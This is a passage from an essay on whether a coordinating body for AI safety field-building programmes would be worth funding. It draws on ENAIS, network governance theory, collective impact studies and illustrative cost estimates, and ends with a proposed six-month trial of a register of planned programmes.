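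Seehrich also proposed an umbrella charity for countries without an AI safety organisation. It would give people a central point of contact and make it easier for them to join the field. Whoever ran it would need to be good at operations and finance, but wouldn't need to know everything going on in AI safety. He advised founders to keep overheads low and to check whether anyone else already offered the same services. EA Germany, for example, could already act as the legal employer of people working on other projects.

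*A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, which describes the field in mid-2025, sets out a larger plan for a counterpart to CEA, or to the Good Food Institute, which supports people developing alternatives to meat. Volunteers would start local groups, the successful ones would grow into national organisations, and several of these would then set up an international one. Each step is a cheap test of the next, since an organiser who can't interest people in one city will find out before anyone has paid for a national office. Groups don't always grow in this order, though. Volunteers started AI Safety Bulgaria in 2024 by organising courses for the whole country, and only later worked on a network in Sofia.

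The international body would also give out money. The author thinks CEA works partly because it can fund groups, and points to the Good Food Institute's local groups, which each get $1,000 a year in basic funding. At that rate, 100 groups would cost $100,000 a year.

In *International AI Safety & Ethics Network*, an application on the funding site Manifund, the consultancy Future Matters sought money for a network of organisations working on AI safety or AI ethics. The network would help its members agree on policy and publicity, which Future Matters thought they had largely failed to do at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The budget gives an idea of what a small coordinating body costs, although the network wasn't mainly for field-building programmes. Future Matters wanted €300,000 for the first year, including €244,000 for a director and one coordinator, and had already raised €155,000.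 It planned to charge members modest fees, but expected these to cover less than half of the network's costs.

Other field-builders have more ambitious ideas. An organisation such as BlueDot could interview other organisations about how their work affects each other, agree with them on what the field should look like, and plan the changes together. This would require an organisation that most of the others trust. Alternatively, researchers and programme staff could each spend part of their week on introductions, events and advice. Coordination then wouldn't depend on a central team, but these people have very little spare time.

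### What existing networks have done

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) is the closest thing to a test of these proposals. European researchers and field-builders launched it in April 2023 and wanted it to be the first place people in Europe would go for information about AI safety. Members filled in a form about their interests and location, and ENAIS added them to a directory where others could look for collaborators. Temporary volunteers ran the network while they looked for money for permanent jobs.

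ENAIS later added a newsletter and monthly calls for field-builders, which it advertised in *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders*. Each call lasted 25 minutes. If 20 organisations each sent one person to every call, they would spend 100 hours a year in total, worth $7,500 at $75 an hour. That is very cheap, but each person would have little more than a minute to speak on each call.

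By October 2025, ENAIS's flagship programme was AIS Collab, which coordinates courses with local organisers and had, by its own account, reached thousands of participants. ENAIS had also helped to start groups in Dublin and the Netherlands. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, ENAIS's former executive director, Gergő Gáspár, looked for people to found a group in a city with several think tanks but no AI safety group with paid staff. These achievements are real, but they mostly come from running courses and starting groups. They don't show whether the directory or the calls led anyone to change a plan, which the funder of a coordinating body would need to know.

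ENAIS has also stayed small. In late 2025 it was looking for a part-time director, and it told organisers of its winter 2026 courses that it couldn't pay facilitators for lack of funding. *A Distributed Approach* suggests that ENAIS has had too little money and that Europe's national organisations aren't yet strong enough to support something bigger. Another possibility is that people wanted the courses more than the coordination.

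The *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* tried to manage without dedicated staff. University groups and advocacy organisations, which had mostly dealt with each other informally, each sent one or two people to monthly meetings. In the first half of 2024, they aimed to try out three activities for people who had finished an introductory course, work out how to approach established academics, and hold a national event for at least 200 people. Small working groups would do the work.

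After the second meeting, it was clear that members didn't have time for the working groups. Volunteers ran many of the organisations, and members had already named lack of capacity as one of their main problems. The forum expected to go back to sharing information and discussing difficulties. ENAIS and several others later advertised for a founding director of a Dutch AI safety organisation, which suggests they had concluded that someone needed to be paid to do the work.

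The Meta Coordination Forum brings together people who lead effective altruism organisations. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, helped to survey 54 AI safety experts for the 2023 forum, and 19 replied. Their suggestions included conferences, offices, courses and outreach to senior professionals, but they weren't asked to assess each other's ideas. They also disagreed about how organisations such as CEA could help. Two were happy with what these organisations were doing, one thought they were badly placed to help, and another wanted them to understand the field better first. The survey isn't evidence that the forum led anyone to start, drop or share out a project.

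Attendance is just as weak a measure. At one point, 23 people had signed up for the Center for Existential Safety's *Existential Safety Strategy Coordination Call*, a monthly meeting for leaders of organisations that work on existential risks. These people clearly want some contact with their peers, but they may all go back to their original plans after the call.

Some coordination needs no coordinating body. In the comments on Seehrich's post, Ollie Base, who worked on CEA's events team, wrote that he was exploring support for a global AI safety conference in 2024. Linda Linsefors, another field-builder, asked how likely he was to go ahead, because she would otherwise try to persuade someone else to run one. She asked publicly because she thought the answer would help others too. Within a few comments, Base had given his estimates and said the main uncertainty was whether research groups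 and funders would support the idea. To be worth paying for, a coordinator would have to make exchanges like this happen much more often.

### Who should run a network

Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), describe three ways to run a network of organisations. Under shared governance, the members run it themselves. With a lead organisation, one member coordinates the others while continuing its own work. The third option is a separate administrative body, which coordinates the members but doesn't provide the services they provide. Provan and Kenis suggest that the best choice depends on four conditions:

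| Arrangement | Trust | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Most members trust each other | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Members mainly trust the lead | Moderate | Fairly low | Moderate |
| Separate body | A moderate number of members trust each other | Moderate to many | Fairly high | High |

Shared skills are those the network needs as a whole, such as maintaining a database or negotiating with a funder. Provan and Kenis argued for the predictions in the table but did not test them. Other researchers have since used their theory in many studies, but there is still much to learn about when and why each arrangement works.

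To measure trust, a would-be coordinator could ask each organisation which of the others it would speak to frankly about an applicant. Twenty organisations form 190 pairs. If only the 19 pairs that include Kairos (10%) trusted each other, Kairos would be the natural lead organisation. If 150 pairs trusted each other, the organisations would have less need of a go-between. Nobody seems to have done this count for AI safety. MATS and Constellation trust Kairos enough to join its Talent Commons pilot, but that is little evidence of whom the other organisations trust.

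More than a hundred organisations work on AI safety, far too many for shared governance, but they don't all need to belong to the same network. Pivotal, LASR Labs and ARENA share a building in London, so their directors could agree on programme dates informally.

Agreement on goals is harder to judge. In the 2023 survey, Justen and colleagues asked what share of the effective altruism community's people and money should go to AI safety over the next year or two, and answers ranged from about 20% to 100%. About eight experts thought the community should pace itself for the next five to ten years, while others thought the next few months or the next year or two were especially important. Most of the 19 respondents were not running training programmes, and their views may have changed since. Still, a coordinating body would probably have trouble writing one strategy for everyone. Agreement on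 a single task is easier, since two directors can disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive and still want to avoid interviewing the same applicants in the same week.

The need for shared skills also depends on the task. Anyone can keep a calendar of application deadlines, but a candidate database such as Talent Commons needs technical and legal skills that a few busy directors are unlikely to have.

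Under this theory, the best arrangement therefore depends on the task. Shared governance suits a few similar fellowships agreeing on dates, and a lead organisation suits Talent Commons, at least while the pilot is small. The case for a separate body is strongest when a task involves many organisations that broadly agree on their goals and need skills that none of them has. Without better information about trust and agreement, nobody can say whether AI safety field-building as a whole meets those conditions.

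Provan and Kenis also describe a tension between running a network efficiently and including everyone in its decisions. If 20 organisations each sent someone to a two-hour meeting every month, they would together spend 480 hours a year in meetings, worth $36,000 at $75 an hour. A separate body can reduce that time by making routine decisions itself, but members may lose interest if it stops consulting them. Provan and Kenis also think members are unlikely to go back to running a network themselves once someone else runs it. Funders should therefore decide, before they open a coordinating body, when they will close it.

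### Evidence from other fields

Collective impact is an approach in which organisations working on the same social problem agree on a common agenda, measure progress in the same way, and rely on a "backbone" organisation to coordinate them. For example, a city's schools, charities and employers might use it to help more children finish school.

*When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute, 2018) studied 25 initiatives in the United States and Canada, eight of which its researchers visited. According to the Collective Impact Forum's *When Is Collective Impact Most Impactful*, collective impact had "undoubtedly contributed" in all eight to the change the initiative sought in the people or places it served.

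That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that coordination works every time. The Collective Impact Forum, which supports people who use the approach, commissioned the study, although it hired outside researchers and several foundations paid for it. In their summary, ORS Impact and Spark Policy Institute thanked hundreds of people for putting their initiatives forward, and people are more likely to volunteer a success than a failure. All eight initiatives the researchers visited had helped, so there was no failure to show what a new backbone organisation should avoid. Contributing to a change is also less than causing it, and a city that sets up a backbone organisation may be hiring more teachers at the same time.

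*Building Impact* (Riehl, Henig and colleagues, 2019) reached a more cautious conclusion. It compared eight collective impact initiatives in education between 2015 and 2017, using documents and more than 290 interviews and observations. It found that the initiatives were a calming force and "show promise". Better relations between a city's schools and charities may be valuable in themselves, but they don't show that children learnt more.

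Since 2005, the United Nations and other aid agencies have worked through clusters in large emergencies. Each cluster is coordinated by a lead agency and brings together the organisations that provide one kind of help, such as shelter, health care or clean water. Evaluators who studied clusters in six countries reported in 2010 that agencies had become better at spotting gaps and avoiding duplicated work. But clusters often left out local organisations, and badly run meetings took up a lot of time. The evaluators relied mainly on visits, interviews and documents, so they couldn't isolate how much the clusters had helped people in the emergencies.

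A cluster's lead agency is expected to fill gaps that other organisations leave, such as a camp without clean water, provided it has the money and can get there safely. Nobody has proposed giving an AI safety coordinator this responsibility. When the Dutch forum identified a need for activities after the introductory course, none of its members was responsible for providing them, and none had time to. A coordinator who finds a gap in AI safety training will be in the same position unless she has a budget or a funder ready to act on her findings.

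### Why organisations might ignore a coordinator

Seehrich's coordinator has no authority, so a director who dislikes her advice can ignore it. Money would give her more influence, but if she made grants, she would become another funder rather than a neutral source of information. A better compromise might be a small fund that pays only for the costs of cooperating. For example, the coordinator could pay the cancellation fee if a fellowship had to cancel a venue to avoid a clash with another.

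Out-of-date information is a more certain problem. Seehrich praised the Future Funding List, a directory of dozens of funders, but found that it still included the FTX Future Fund on 19 January 2023, more than two months after the fund's collapse. An applicant who trusted the list could have spent days applying to a defunct fund.

Directories go out of date because the people who have to update them gain little from doing so. Seehrich says that EA Hub, which tried to list every member of the effective altruism community, failed because it required too much of each person. When ENAIS launched, one early supporter complained of losing about ten minutes' work because the membership form didn't save answers on a phone. Seehrich suggests listing only people who coordinate others, probably no more than about 200 worldwide, so that a handful of people could maintain the list. A coordinator could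 also ask for very few details, phone people instead of sending a form, and delete any entry that nobody had confirmed for three months.

A coordinator would also have to avoid making everyone think alike. Some field-builders want ratings of the most promising projects, like those charity evaluators publish for donors, so that newcomers don't have to assess dozens of ideas alone. Others think a consensus ranking would be more likely to reflect groupthink than wisdom, and would rather field-builders got to know each other's projects and made up their own minds. Ratings could even create duplication, because if a coordinator ranked research bootcamps first, five founders might each decide to start one.

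Publishing facts, such as what each programme teaches and how many places it has, is safer than publishing opinions. If a coordinator does publish opinions, she could ask several people to rate each project separately and show how much their ratings differ. In the 2023 survey, an average would have hidden that some experts wanted to put about five times as much into AI safety as others did.

A coordinating body might also start competing with the organisations it coordinates. Funders can count the people who take a course much more easily than they can count duplicated courses that never happened, so a coordinating body that is short of money has a reason to start running programmes. Once it does, another course provider may hesitate to share next year's plans with it. This may be less of a problem for ENAIS, because AIS Collab works with local organisers rather than replacing them. Future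 Matters tried to reassure potential members by pointing out that it didn't promote policy positions of its own. A body that coordinates training could similarly promise not to run training programmes itself.

Even a neutral coordinator can make things worse. Future Matters warned that its network might cause conflict between AI safety and AI ethics organisations, leaving them less willing to cooperate than if nobody had tried to coordinate them. It also feared that the first members might shape the network in ways that put others off. It estimated that the network would need about a dozen active organisations taking part by the end of the first year to be worth turning into an independent organisation.

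### Whether it would pay for itself

Suppose that each year a coordinating body costs $300,000 and saves 20 organisations 100 hours each. If an hour of their time is worth $75, the body saves them $150,000, or half of what it costs. These figures are invented, but the cost seems realistic for a body with two staff, judging by Future Matters's budget.

The other half would probably have to come from preventing programmes that the field doesn't need. If a needless fellowship would waste $600,000 in fixed costs, the body has to prevent one every four years to break even. The answer depends heavily on how much time it saves:

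| Hours saved per organisation each year | Value of hours saved | Cost still to recover | Needless programmes it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $300,000 | One every 2 years |
| 50 | $75,000 | $225,000 | One every 2 years and 8 months |
| 100 | $150,000 | $150,000 | One every 4 years |
| 150 | $225,000 | $75,000 | One every 8 years |
| 200 | $300,000 | $0 | None |

A saving of 100 hours is optimistic, because it amounts to about two hours a week for every organisation, including those that run only one programme a year. The time members spend on the coordinating body also reduces the saving. A two-hour monthly meeting takes 24 hours a year, which would leave a saving of 76 hours. The body would then have to prevent a needless programme about every three years.

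If the coordinator warns four founders about duplication, and a funder would have rejected three of them anyway, she has prevented only one programme. But a duplicate may waste money for longer than a year. If the programme would have run for three years with fixed costs of $600,000 a year, preventing it would save $1.8 million, which would cover the body's shortfall for 12 years.

The coordinator could also discourage a founder whose programme is worth running. If she persuades one founder to drop a needless programme and another to drop one that would have been worth $600,000 more than it cost, the field is no better off. She is most likely to make this mistake when two programmes have similar plans but would reach different people. She should therefore tell founders what others are planning and leave the decision to them.

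A smaller body would need to achieve much less to justify its cost. A coordinator who worked two days a week might cost $60,000 a year, including expenses. She would break even by saving 20 organisations 40 hours each, even if she never prevented a duplicate programme. Funders should also consider what they could do without her. Sharing two-line summaries of applicants' plans might catch many of the same duplicates for almost nothing.

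### A six-month trial

A funder who is unsure whether to pay for a coordinating body could start with one task that nobody is doing, which is keeping track of programmes that people have decided to run but haven't yet announced. A programme's plans are easiest to change at this stage, but a public directory can't list it yet. Public directories can list existing programmes, and a member of the AISafety.com team told Seehrich that the site now keeps a database of field-building ideas.

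The coordinator could ask 12 programmes for their plans for the next year, including their dates, subjects, number of places and the organisations they hope to recruit mentors from. Only programmes that shared their own plans would see the others'. Before starting, she should ask Coefficient Giving, Kairos and AISafety.com whether anyone is already doing this, since two people can easily build the same thing, as Singh's weekend on Refr showed.

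The coordinator also needs a user who has a decision to make and promises to check the register first. This could be a fellowship director who has to choose dates and approach mentors for next summer by the end of January. If the coordinator can't find even one director who will promise this, she can stop before spending any money.

The trial could last six months and cost $30,000, with the coordinator working two days a week. She and the funder should agree in advance on what would justify continuing. For example:

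| What to measure | Minimum for continuing |
|---|---|
| Programmes that have confirmed their plans in the past 60 days | 9 of 12 |
| Decisions that changed because of the register | 3 |
| Time that each programme spends on it | No more than 5 hours |
| Programmes willing to pay $1,000 for another year | 6 of 12 |

The second measure is the most important and the easiest to exaggerate. Each director should write down her plans before she sees the register, and someone other than the coordinator should ask her three months later what she changed and why. A change of date counts if she moved the event to avoid a clash, but not if her venue cancelled. The fourth measure is useful because people may say they like a free service that they wouldn't miss.

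The funder shouldn't require the coordinator to prevent a whole programme during the trial. A body that prevented one every four years could be well worth its cost, but it would have only about a one in eight chance of doing so in any six months. Smaller changes, to dates, mentors and subjects, should happen more often and would at least show that directors use the information.

The coordinator would lose her job if the trial failed, so she would have a reason to interpret the results generously. The funder could reduce this pressure by promising her two months' pay after the trial, whatever the result, and asking one of the directors and an outsider to judge whether the trial met the minimums. If it missed any, the coordinator would close the register, delete the unpublished plans and write a short public account of what went wrong. The next person with the same idea could then read that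 account before asking the same 12 directors for their time.
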